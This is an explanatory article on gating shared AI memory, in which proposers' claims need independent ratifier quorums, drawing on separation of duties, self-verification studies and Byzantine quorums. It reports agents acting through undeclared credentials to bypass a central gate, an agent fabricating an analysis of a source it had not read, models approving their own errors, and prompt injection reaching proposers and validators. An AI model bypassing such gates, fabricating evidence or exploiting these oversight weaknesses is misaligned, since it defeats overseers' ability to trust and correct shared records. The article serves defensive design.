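# Separating Proposers from Ratifiers in AI Systems, and Quorums of Independent Witnesses

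## What proposers, ratifiers and witnesses do

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run programs and write down what it finds. Organisations now often put several agents on the same work and give them a common record, such as a shared memory, a code repository or a list of proved results. Farley (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard), describes a widely adopted pattern in which a language model compiles raw sources into a set of interlinked documents and maintains them. People and other agents read these records and act on them, so somebody has to decide what goes in.

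In one family of safeguards, the agent that drafts an entry may suggest it, but other parties must approve it before anyone relies on it. Many versions require several approvals from parties that have examined the matter independently. Banks, accountants and armed forces have long used versions of this arrangement.

### A false note about payments

A hypothetical team of six agents keeps shared notes on an online shop's payment system. One agent looks up what to do when a payment fails and opens an outdated page. The page describes an earlier version of the system, which recognised and ignored duplicate payment requests, as the current version does not. A payment that went through can look failed if the confirmation never arrives, and retrying it then charges the customer twice. The agent proposes a note saying that failed payments can safely be retried, and the other five agents vote on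 it.

The note is a claim, meaning a statement, presented with evidence, that someone wants a system to treat as established. Its evidence is the outdated page. The agent that wrote the note is the proposer, though a human could also be one. Promotion turns a claim from a proposal into something others may rely on. Each of the five voters is a ratifier, which can be any person, model or program whose approval counts towards promotion. The quorum is the set of approvals that a rule requires before promotion, here any three of the five. The gate is the only component that can write a promoted claim, and it does so only when the quorum and any other conditions are met.

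A witness is a ratifier that reaches its judgement without relying on the proposer or the other ratifiers. An agent that votes yes because the proposer's summary reads well, or after seeing two colleagues do so, is a ratifier but not a witness. An agent that opens the current documentation for itself, or sends the same test payment twice and counts the charges, is a witness. Most of the difficulty with these safeguards is in finding out how many approvals came from witnesses, which is much harder than counting the approvals.

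An admission policy can do more than promote or reject a claim. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment in which six agents share a store of beliefs. For each candidate claim, the policy can promote it, request more evidence, keep it private, or abstain. Only promotion changes the store, and every agent can retrieve the promoted claim from the next round onwards. Agents can also share a claim without promoting it if it carries a suitable label. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a design for communication between people's personal agent systems, attaches four fields to each claim: its source, its verification status, a confidence grade, and an instruction to treat it as a hypothesis to test. The receiving agent can then use the claim as a lead without taking it as a fact.

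After a claim is promoted, readers tend to use it as a premise without checking it. Suppose that a week later one of the six agents has to write the code that handles failed payments. It searches the notes, finds the false entry on retries and builds on it. It has little reason to reopen the original page, since the notes are meant to spare it that work. Whoever reads the finished code will see a design decision, with no sign that it is based on an old web page.

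Li and colleagues give two reasons why this is worse in a shared memory than in a private one. First, an error does more harm when more agents later read it. Second, an agent that restates a belief it has retrieved adds agreement without adding evidence, so the claim can be stored again with more apparent support than it had before.

The error can occur without a model inventing anything. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), a specification for document stores that agents consult, opens with an imagined procurement agent that approves a vendor under an outdated risk threshold. The search index held both the archived policy and the current one, and the agent retrieved the archived one, which was relevant and had once been correct. An auditor noticed the error six months later, but no record showed which version the agent had read.

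### Who can write, and who can refuse

Dividing the roles achieves little if the proposer can still write to the notes by another route. Several recent designs therefore let neither proposers nor ratifiers write to them. In *EULER* (2026), a multi-agent system for mathematical discovery, the working agents can propose claims but cannot change which ones are listed as established. The verifiers cannot mark a claim as true either. They file records, such as one showing that Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepted a particular declaration in a particular environment. A central updater compares these records with the requirements for that type of claim and assigns the claim's status.

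*Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for agents that run for long periods, treats models, tools and even human operators as untrusted proposers. Approvers supply signed evidence, and only a separate engine changes the state. The system checks each proposal against the permissions in force before the proposal, so an agent cannot give itself a new right and use it to approve the same request.

A gate can also test whether the evidence is still current. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) lets an agent work from an old snapshot of the world, but the agent's proposal takes effect only if every dependency declared in it is current at the moment of admission. Unrelated changes do not block the proposal. Applied to the payment note, this rule would compare the version of the page that the proposer read with the latest version and stop the promotion, but only if the proposer had declared the page as a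 dependency and the system had a record of the newer version.

Adding agents does not by itself add checks. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an analysis of permissions in agent systems, distinguishes authority replication, where each added agent can use a power on its own, from authority separation, where more agents must act together to use it. If each of the six agents could write to the notes on its own, any one of them could add a false claim. With a gate and a quorum of three, a claim enters the notes only if its proposer and three other agents support it.

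Ratifiers must also be able to refuse. *Let's Call It Two-Key Engineering* (Goldsmith, 2026), a newsletter issue from a vendor of automation services, points out that a refusal has to stop the action and end up somewhere people will see it. Without a way to do this, an approval step collects signatures but doesn't control which actions go ahead.

### How five votes become one judgement

The simplest failure is a proposer that approves its own claim. If the agent that misread the page also has a vote, or if the system asks that agent to "act as reviewer" and counts its answer, the agent approves its error using the same judgement that produced it.

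Suppose instead that the proposer has no vote, and that the five ratifiers are separate agents running on the same model with the same instructions. Each examines the claim alone. Retrying after a failure is sensible in much software, so a model with a strong prior toward retrying may find the note plausible all five times. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) names this failure and gives the example of a request to widen a software account's powers from reading to writing. Several AI validators inspect the same request and evidence, and each proves its identity, answers in time and signs correctly. They approve, and the change breaches a boundary that the system was supposed to keep. The paper calls a validator "honest" if it follows the voting protocol, even if its judgment is wrong. It lists shared model weights, training data, prompts, retrieval sources and tools among the possible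 common causes.

Using five different models from five companies would remove much of that overlap, but the panel could still fail if its sources share an origin. For example, one ratifier might read the outdated page, another the proposer's summary of it, and a third a troubleshooting guide based on it. Each may reason soundly, but all three reach the wrong answer because everything they know about retries comes from that page. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) explains that this is hard to notice from inside the system because, as agents summarise and recirculate reports, the agreement between the reports can become more visible than their common source. An inference that one agent added can then be mistaken for one that several have verified.

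*Grading the Narrators* (2026) adapts to AI knowledge systems the methods of hadith scholars, who judge reports about the Prophet Muhammad partly by the people who passed them on. It cites a model in which the combined probability of error falls roughly as *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the error probability of one chain of transmission and *n* is the number of independent chains. Suppose each ratifier wrongly approves a claim like the payment note one time in five, and the rule requires all five to approve. If their errors are independent, the false note passes with probability 0.2⁵, or about once in 3,000 cases. If a single cause decides all five votes, it passes one time in five, as it would with a single ratifier, although the log of votes would look the same as if the errors were independent.

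These failures need different repairs. If the proposer loses its vote, the panel still has five copies of one model. Replacing the copies with different models doesn't fix the outdated page, and supplying a newer page doesn't help if the panel's shared model misreads it.

### Honest error and deliberate deception

The proposer in the payment example made an honest mistake, but an attacker could cause the same error deliberately. Someone who wants the shop to charge its customers twice could edit the page, or hide instructions in it for the agent to follow, a technique known as prompt injection. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for vetting the changes that agents make to cloud systems, covers both mistakes and attacks. It counts stale evidence among the ways an agent can fail without anyone intending harm. Its list of attacks includes a proposer under an adversary's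 control, planted instructions, and tampering with the measurements on which the validators rely. Planted instructions can also reach the validators, who have to read the proposal and its evidence in order to judge them.

In research on agreement among machines, a Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way, including telling different peers different things and colluding with others. Classical protocols keep the remaining machines in agreement as long as the number of Byzantine participants stays below a limit. He and Yu argue that a designer could safely treat every mistaken AI validator as Byzantine, but would then miss a useful distinction. In their account, honest mistakes that support the same false claim threaten the truth of the record, while scattered mistakes mainly prevent good claims from being accepted.

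To get past a quorum, a deceiver needs accomplices, several identities, or a way to mislead the ratifiers. An honest error can get through if enough witnesses happen to make the same mistake, which is likely when they share models and sources. A safeguard against one problem therefore may not work against the other. Digital signatures stop an outsider from forging votes, but *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026), a proposal for verifying changes to an agent's stored state, states that authentic signatures establish who issued a judgement, and that its correctness is a separate assumption. Checking the date of the payment page would catch the honest mistake but miss a forger who types in today's date. A panel of varied models might avoid a shared blind spot, but it would not help if one actor controlled three of the five votes.

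### Older versions of the rule

Accountants call the principle separation of duties. Usually, different people authorise a transaction, hold the asset, keep the record and reconcile the accounts, so fraud requires collusion. Banks use a two-role form called maker-checker, in which one employee enters a transaction and another confirms it.

The military version dates from the late 1950s. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, the "two-man rule" required two individuals to act simultaneously to fire any American nuclear weapon. Fred Charles Iklé studied the danger at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, and his report *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958) proposed locks on the weapons themselves. He recalled, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, that his study had also recommended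 keeping two people in charge of critical controls at all times, because until then a lone airman might have had access to a weapon. The Air Force's stated aim, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, is that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", which covers mistakes as well as deliberate misuse.

In computer security, the idea became "separation of privilege". Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes the classic statement of the principle, which credits R. Needham with seeing its relevance to computers in 1973. According to this statement, once a mechanism needs two keys and different parties hold them, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat it. The Clark-Wilson model later made separation of duties part of a formal account of data integrity. An Internet-Draft by Schrock now applies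 the two-person rule to AI agents, requiring two or more distinct, accountable humans to each authorise an irreversible action.

The analogy with missile crews is limited because launch officers only check that an order is genuine. They compare its code with a sealed copy, and the two either match or don't. Nobody asks the officers whether the order is wise. The ratifiers of the payment note have to judge whether a statement about the world is true, and two careful people can make the same mistake about that. However old the practice of double-checking is, we need evidence to know how often it catches such mistakes among humans.

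The proposer and ratifier go by several names. Goldsmith uses "proposer" and "ratifier", while *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to automating the work of coding agents, uses the banking terms "maker" and "checker". Designs that also have a gate usually give it a separate name.

| Design | Proposer | Ratifier | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EULER* | execution agent | verifier | centralized state updater |
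| *Beyond Memory* | untrusted proposer | evaluator or approver | activation engine |
| He and Yu, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* | proposer agent | validator | sovereign execution gate |

"Witness" varies in meaning more than the other terms. In *The Cognitive Continuity Test* it means a signed record of a change rather than a party that observes it, and in *Grading the Narrators* the nearest equivalent is a chain of narrators that shares no member with another chain. Whether a verifier, validator or checker counts as a witness for a quorum depends on what it had read, and from whom, before it gave its judgement.

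## Keeping the proposer from approving its own claim

A proposer that reviews its own claim may miss an error because of the same blind spot that caused it. It can still see its original reasoning, which may anchor its second judgement to the first. It may also prefer its own work to better work by others, or gain something if the claim is approved.

The worry about gain comes from human fraud. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) gives the example of someone who can both create and approve purchase orders, and so can invent an order and pocket the money. An agent that earns a higher score for every note it gets into a shared memory would have a similar incentive, although this is an analogy and not an experimental result. Experiments on language models have examined blind spots, anchoring and favouritism.

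### A second look at one's own answer

*Cross-Context Review* (2026), a paper about moving review into a fresh session, summarizes two earlier studies of self-correction. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and found no successful self-correction based on feedback from prompted models, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

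A model that misses its own error might lack the knowledge to see it, or might have the knowledge and not apply it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these cases by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The "blind spot" is the share of accuracy that a model loses when the error moves from the user's message to its own reply. If a model recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its reply, its blind spot would be 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, and was smaller for two Anthropic models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models often had the knowledge and failed to use it.

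Those errors were planted, unlike the mistakes an honest proposer makes. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or still failed to apply it. The models were answering questions and hadn't been told to act as reviewers, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a reviewer would catch. Still, it suggests that disguising the author of a false note would help a gate catch few of the natural errors that matter to it.

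*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested self-approval more directly. A model answered a question about a medical image, and the same model then judged in a fresh context whether the frozen answer was correct. Across six small open-weight models and five datasets, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average. In 27 of the 30 model-dataset pairs, they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected correct ones.

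That could be general leniency, so every model also judged wrong answers from all six models without knowing which had produced them. After Jin and colleagues adjusted for lenient verifiers and for models whose errors look convincing to all verifiers, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the verifier had produced it. At those odds, a verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

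Hiding the answer did not help much. When the models solved the question again without seeing their first attempt, they returned the same wrong answer, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases, so anchoring explains only part of the failure. More rounds didn't help much either. In a five-turn loop where the model revised its answer using its own verdicts, it ended up accepting a wrong answer in between 66.9% and 96.0% of the cases it had initially got wrong, depending on the dataset, and corrected between 1.5% and 5.9%.

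The 71.0% should not be applied to notes about payment systems, because in a comparison of five of these models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) does support the direction of the effect. It reports that models lean towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and their own model family, and that strong reasoning models gain least from verifying their own work. A model that seldom errs also has less to gain from any check, but the finding gives no reason to think self-approval becomes safe as models improve.

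### Favouritism or poor judgement

Researchers have also tested whether models prefer their own work to a rival's. In experiments on news summaries, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) reported a link between a model's ability to recognise its own text and its preference for that text. Such a preference is justified when the model's own writing is better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with an outside "gold" judgement of the same answer, and counts only the difference as bias.

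Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with checkable answers in maths, factual knowledge and programming. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others, judging every pair twice with the order swapped. Most of the self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on maths questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, it was right 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% on factual questions.

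The two maths figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. The 86% matters more for a gate, because a gate exists to catch the proposer's mistakes, and this model judged its own work poorly when it had made one.

A judge that votes for its own inferior answer may have found the question too hard to judge, rather than being attached to its answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added a control for this that earlier work lacked. The study replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for the substitute. Only the excess over this baseline counts as favouring itself. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline.

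When they reran the news-summary experiments, the effect reversed. GPT-4 supported its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries, by about 18 percentage points on one news collection and 23 on the other. But on a test of factual knowledge, seven of the eleven judges still favoured themselves by a statistically significant margin, with Llama-3.3-70B doing so by 23.3 points. Chen and colleagues had found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent results, and some Qwen models became more biased. The labels Roytburg and colleagues used also have a weakness, because other language models decided which answer was better on open-ended tasks.

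The same explanation may account for some of the effect in the medical study. A model's own wrong answers all come from questions it failed, while other models' wrong answers include some to questions it could have solved. It would then accept more of its own errors even without a bias toward its own answers.

Both explanations are reasons to take away the proposer's vote, but they call for different replacements. Any other model would do if the problem were the proposer's bias toward its own claims. But if the problem is that the judge cannot answer the question, a replacement with the same gap in its knowledge will approve the false payment note almost as readily as the proposer did.

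### Who may hold both roles

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson published a computer security model that gave a formal account of this exclusion, based on commercial practice. It divides data into protected items and input that nobody has vouched for yet. Only approved programs can alter protected items, and a program that takes in such input must either turn it into a valid protected item or reject it. A proposed note about payments is input of the second kind, and promotion makes it a protected item.

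The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which items, and the programs log enough to reconstruct each operation. To separate duties, Clark and Wilson required that different people perform the steps of a transaction and that whoever certifies a program may not run it. Applied to the six agents, the second requirement means none may edit the gate's rules or its list of ratifiers. Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing the people for an operation at random, so that two colluders could not count on working together.

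Simon and Zurko point out that administrators had to maintain these lists by hand and seldom revised them. The model did not record who had certified a program, so the administrator had to remember. Nash and Poland describe a product in wide commercial use that protected financial transactions and separated duties sensibly but did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules.

Part of the difficulty was that "separation of duty" had several meanings. Under static separation, a person eligible for one role can never hold the other. Dynamic separation lets the same person hold both, within limits that depend on what that person is doing or has already done. Simon and Zurko collected the variants, which would have quite different consequences for the payment note.

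| Variant | Rule | Effect on the payment note |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody can ever hold both roles | An agent that writes notes can never approve anyone's |
| Simple dynamic | Nobody can hold both roles at the same time | The proposer can submit the note, switch roles and approve it |
| Object-based | Nobody can act twice on the same item | The proposer cannot approve the note, but cannot correct it after a rejection either |
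| Operational | Nobody's roles can together cover every action in a task | If proposing and approving are the only actions, this works like static separation |
| History-based | Nobody can perform every action in a task on the same item | The proposer can revise this note and approve other agents' notes |

Simon and Zurko consider static separation too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. The same problem arises in a team of six agents, where the agent that knows most about payments may be the best author of one note and the best judge of the next. History-based separation lets that agent do both by recording who has done what to which item.

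However, the rule needs to be stricter when there is a quorum. If the designer counts each approval as a separate action, a proposer that casts one of three approvals has not performed every action, so the rule allows it. The gate has to bar the proposer from casting any of the approvals.

### How the gate works, step by step

The gate first receives a fixed version of the claim together with its evidence. In *Authority at Commit Time*, a proposal lists the facts and policies it depends on and the versions of the model, prompts and tools that produced it. It also includes hashes of its evidence, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the evidence. If anyone could edit the payment note during voting, three ratifiers could approve three different texts and the gate would count this as agreement.

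The proposer must have no other way to write to the notes. An experiment in *Authority at Commit Time* shows how hard it is to notice when it has one. When every action went through the central service, the service's records and an independent log each showed 18 actions. The author then gave agents credentials that worked directly on the outside system, and the agents took eight more actions. The service's own records remained consistent and contained no trace of them. Comparing those records with the independent log revealed all eight within about 61 to 130 milliseconds, but only after they had happened. The test ran on a single machine, with a log that was complete by construction. For the payment note, the proposer should therefore lose its database password, since an audit may find the false entry only after another agent has relied on it.

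Next, the gate lists the eligible ratifiers, leaving out the proposer and everyone else who contributed to the claim. Suppose one agent found the outdated page and suggested the rule about retries, and another just typed up the note. If the gate excludes only the agent whose name is on the note, the agent that made the mistake can still vote for the claim. The gate can identify these contributors from Simon and Zurko's record of people, actions and items, provided that the system logs finding evidence and editing text as actions.

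The eligible ratifiers then examine the claim. Each has to be able to look for evidence that the proposer did not select, by opening the current documentation or running a test payment. If the proposer sends them only the outdated page, each can compare the note with the page, find that they match, and approve in good faith. Their three votes then establish only that the proposer copied the page accurately, not how the payment system behaves now.

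Each approval must refer to the exact text that the ratifier read, which the gate can ensure by storing a hash of that text with the vote. Suppose the ratifiers approve a note saying that an agent may retry a failed payment after confirming in the payment log that the first attempt did not go through. The proposer then shortens it to "failed payments can be retried". If the votes were tied to the note's title or number, they would carry over to the new version, which nobody approved. Tying them to the text means that any edit cancels them and voting starts again. Voting again on harmless edits takes extra time, but exempting those edits would require someone to decide which ones are harmless, and the proposer is the party most likely to consider its own edits harmless.

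Once the quorum is complete, the gate compares the declared dependencies with their latest versions. In *Authority at Commit Time*, this check also covers the required models and tools. An agent whose proposal is stale must discard the attempt, load the current state and do the work again. If everything is current, the service runs its current verifier and only then reserves the action for execution. It compares and reserves in one indivisible operation, because otherwise someone could update the payment page between the check and the write.

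A later change does not undo an admission that was valid when the service made it. This rule suits a one-time payment better than a note that agents may consult for months, so a shared memory needs some way to reopen promoted claims when their sources change.

Finally, a refusal must stop the claim and leave a record where people will look. *Authority at Commit Time* distinguishes stale proposals from those that fail verification, and requires a failed proposal to be reworked, blocked or escalated. In a test of three runs of a workflow that the author had written, the service rejected every incomplete proposal, identified the missing item and admitted the corrected version. When the service is unavailable, work waits and no agent may approve proposals locally.

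Without a record of refusals, a proposer can keep resubmitting the same false note until a panel approves it. If each panel independently had a one in ten chance of wrongly approving the note, seven attempts would give it a better than even chance of approval. The design in *Authority at Commit Time* gives each attempt a new identity but keeps the identity of the task. A gate that did the same could show the seventh panel the first six decisions.

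### A shared memory with a human ratifier

Few records exist of such gates in daily use. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found that these works deal more with storing and retrieving information than with governing it. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a running system in which agents can propose entries for a shared memory and a human operator decides which to ratify. In April 2026 the memory held 12 records of events, 10 of them ratified, and 8 ratified principles.

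Before these rules existed, an automatic memory file had collected three false entries, all plausible enough to go unnoticed until an audit. Nobody had counted the file's total entries, so there is no error rate to compare with later practice. Under the new process, a reviewer found defects in a proposed version of the system's registry and marked it as failed, and a revised version passed. The failed version and the reason it failed stayed on file.

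The system also failed after the rules were in place, when an agent fabricated an analysis of a source it had not read. The operator recorded the event and ratified a principle that agents should abstain rather than invent. Cuadros and colleagues present this as evidence that governance helps a system learn from failures, and they do not claim that it prevents them. That is a fair reading, but adopting a principle does not show that fabrication declined, and they report no measurement of whether agents followed it.

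The incident shows that the gate cannot establish whether the proposer read the source. The hash proves only that a particular document accompanied the claim, and the date check proves only that it was the latest version. To notice that the proposer hadn't read it, a ratifier would have to open the source and compare it with the analysis. The final decision here also rested with one operator, and Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge that such a person can become a bottleneck, introduce biases, or lack the expertise to judge a claim.

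### One model in both roles

Many systems use the same model as both proposer and ratifier, with different instructions for each role. A sceptic can fairly call this a separation in name only. Simon and Zurko encountered a similar problem with human users, who may have several accounts. They wanted a system to group each user's accounts, because a rule that separates only accounts lets someone log in with a second account and approve their own order.

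Two agents running on one model can resemble two users or one user with two accounts, depending on the threat. If a web page with hidden instructions has reached only the proposer's session, a second session with its own permissions is a real obstacle to the attack. If the cause is a mistaken belief that the model acquired in training, both sessions share it. The medical study tested this second case by having models review their own work in fresh contexts without being told who wrote it, and they still accepted most of their own errors.

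The objection is therefore valid for the ratifier's approval, but much of the gate still works. The lock on writing, the link between votes and text, and the comparison of versions do not depend on the ratifier's opinion. They would stop a late edit or an undeclared second route into the notes even if every agent ran on the same model.

A ratifier that shares the proposer's model can also do somewhat better with a narrower task. Jin and colleagues had a model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. When the two answers differed, the model turned the difference into one small question about the image. A fresh session answered that question without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule determined whether the observation supported the original. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. For the payment note, this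 would mean asking a fresh session whether the current documentation says that the system ignores duplicate requests, without mentioning retries or the note.

That is a useful filter, but it missed about three-quarters of the false acceptances. A gate can use it to reject claims early. It should not count the same model's approval as one of the quorum's independent judgements.

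## How a quorum turns votes into a decision

Someone has to decide in advance how many approvals a gate requires. That number determines both how often the gate promotes a false claim and how often it holds back a true one.

Suppose that five witnesses examine every note proposed for the payment team's memory. Each approves a false note with probability 0.2 and a true note with probability 0.9 (both figures are invented), and their errors are independent. If a rule requires *k* approvals from *n* witnesses, and each witness approves with probability *p*, the probability of promotion is

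$$P(\text{promotion}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *i* witnesses approve. Under a three-of-five rule, there are ten ways to choose three witnesses, so the probability that exactly three approve a false note is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12%. Exactly four approvals add 0.64% and five add 0.03%, for a total of 5.8%. For true notes, *p* = 0.9, and by the same sum the rule promotes 99.1% of them.

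| Approvals required | False notes promoted | True notes promoted | Share of promoted notes that are false, if 10% of proposals are false | The same share, if 90% of proposals are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67.2% | over 99.9% | 7.0% | 86% |
| 2 of 5 | 26.3% | over 99.9% | 2.8% | 70% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% | 0.6% | 34% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 91.9% | 0.08% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59.0% | 0.006% | 0.5% |

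Requiring five approvals instead of three cuts false promotions by a factor of about 180, but it also raises the share of true notes held back from 1% to 41%. Four approvals would be a reasonable compromise for many teams.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) measured a similar trade-off with three AI classifiers that identified members of the public among the speakers at council meetings. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the best precision of any combination, with 93.0% of the speakers they labelled as public being members of the public. Accepting a label from either of two classifiers gave the best recall, finding 85.4% of the public speakers. Requiring a majority of all three gave the best balance of precision and recall. The three classifiers ran on the same model, so their errors were not independent, but 24% to 30% of each classifier's errors were ones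 that neither of the others made.

### What a passed vote means

The gate promotes 5.8% of false notes, but a reader of the memory wants to know what share of the promoted notes are false. That share depends on how many of the proposals are false. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are false, a three-of-five gate promotes about 6 false notes and 892 true ones. If 900 are false, equally accurate witnesses promote about 52 false notes and 99 true ones, so about a third of the promoted notes are false. A careless or hostile proposer can therefore degrade the memory just by submitting many false claims.

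A reader learns more from the exact count than from the fact that a note passed. With these witnesses, each approval multiplies the odds that the note is true by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each rejection divides them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. Five approvals therefore multiply the odds by about 1,845, a four-to-one vote by about 51, and a three-to-two vote by only about 1.4. If nine in ten proposals are false, a note that passes three to two is false about 86% of the time.

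In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate the same effect for 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. A gate should therefore store the vote count with the claim, so that an agent about to rely on the claim can see how narrowly it passed.

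Some dissent is normal even on a good panel. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but Sasahara and colleagues find that about 61% of votes will have at least two advisers on each side.

### When more witnesses help

The best-known result on majority voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem concerns voters who are independently right with the same probability, which is above one half. As an odd-numbered group of such voters grows, its majority becomes more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) also states the assumptions that there are exactly two options and that every voter picks exactly one of them.

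If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. When voters are worse than chance, the effect reverses, and a single voter does better than any panel. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%.

Average accuracy can hide this problem, because a witness may recognise true claims well but often miss false ones. A majority becomes reliable on both only if each witness is right more than half the time on each. The models that Jin and colleagues tested accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. If five independent witnesses accepted false notes at that rate, a majority would promote 85% of them, and a larger panel would promote even more.

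Lenient witnesses can still be useful if they approve true notes more often than false ones. Suppose they approve 71% of false notes and 95% of true notes. In a very large panel of independent witnesses, the share approving a note would be close to those rates, so a threshold of 85% would accept true notes and reject false ones, while a simple majority would accept both. No threshold can help if witnesses approve true and false notes equally often.

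### Agreeing on one record

So far, one trusted gate has counted all the votes. Some systems have no such gate, and several machines each keep a copy of the record. A faulty machine could then send the others conflicting reports about which version of a note the group had promoted. Byzantine quorums prevent the copies on the non-faulty machines from diverging.

Let *f* be the largest number of faulty members that the system must tolerate. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members when messages can arrive arbitrarily late. Since *f* faulty members may never reply, a group of *n* members has to act on *n* − *f* replies. But the silent members may be honest and slow, in which case as many as *f* of the replies came from faulty members. The remaining *n* − 2*f* honest replies must outnumber those *f*, so *n* must be greater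 than 3*f*.

With exactly 3*f* + 1 members, the protocol requires 2*f* + 1 of them to support each step. Two such quorums have 4*f* + 2 places between them but only 3*f* + 1 members to fill them, so they share at least *f* + 1 members. At most *f* of those are faulty, so at least one is honest.

With *f* = 1 and *n* = 4, the agents are A, B, C and D, and a quorum is three. D is faulty and tells A and B that the note allows retries, but tells C that it forbids them. A, B and D can form a quorum for the first version. C and D can sign the second version, but they need A or B to complete a quorum, and both have already signed the first version and will not sign a conflicting one for the same entry. If there were only three agents, A, C and D, and a quorum were two, D could form one quorum with A and another with C, and the record would contain two conflicting versions of the entry.

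The quorum must grow if the group has more than 3*f* + 1 members. Among ten agents with *f* = 2, two groups of five may not overlap, and quorums need seven members to guarantee that any two share an honest one. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) was the first general study of what quorums require when members can fail in arbitrary ways.

Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, sums up the principle: "we can trust the group but not the individuals". The group can be trusted on which entry it recorded and in what order, but not on whether the entry is true. Castro and Liskov point out that a faulty user with permission to write can still store "garbage data" in a shared file. Every honest copy will then contain that data, because the machines in their design carry out fixed operations that give every honest copy the same result.

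Unlike these machines, an honest witness can misjudge a claim. If all four agents are honest and have the error rates given earlier, a three-of-four rule promotes 2.7% of false notes and 94.8% of true ones. If an attacker controls one agent and has it approve every false note, only two of the other three need to err, and false promotions rise to 10.4%. If the attacker has it reject every true note, the gate promotes only 72.9% of them. The quorum keeps the record consistent in both cases.

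Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, observed such a failure in their own protocol. Ten agents, two of them faulty, judged whether evidence supported a climate claim. Five of the eight honest agents found the evidence insufficient and three found it sufficient. The two faulty agents voted with the three, and a fixed tie-break rule decided the five-to-five vote in their favour. All five signatures were valid and everyone agreed on the outcome, but the verdict was wrong. Requiring a lead of at least one vote would have prevented this. To guarantee that the winner is also the leading verdict among honest agents, the lead must exceed *f*, and even then those agents may be mistaken.

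*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses 2*f* + 1 agents instead of 3*f* + 1 by treating a model's mistakes like crashes. The comparison is loose because, unlike a crashed machine, a mistaken model still returns an answer, and that answer looks like any other. If a trusted counter tallies the votes, the correct answers among 2*f* + 1 agents can still outvote up to *f* wrong ones, but there is no guarantee that at most *f* agents will be wrong. For the five witnesses, *f* is 2, yet three or more approve a false note 5.8% of the time.

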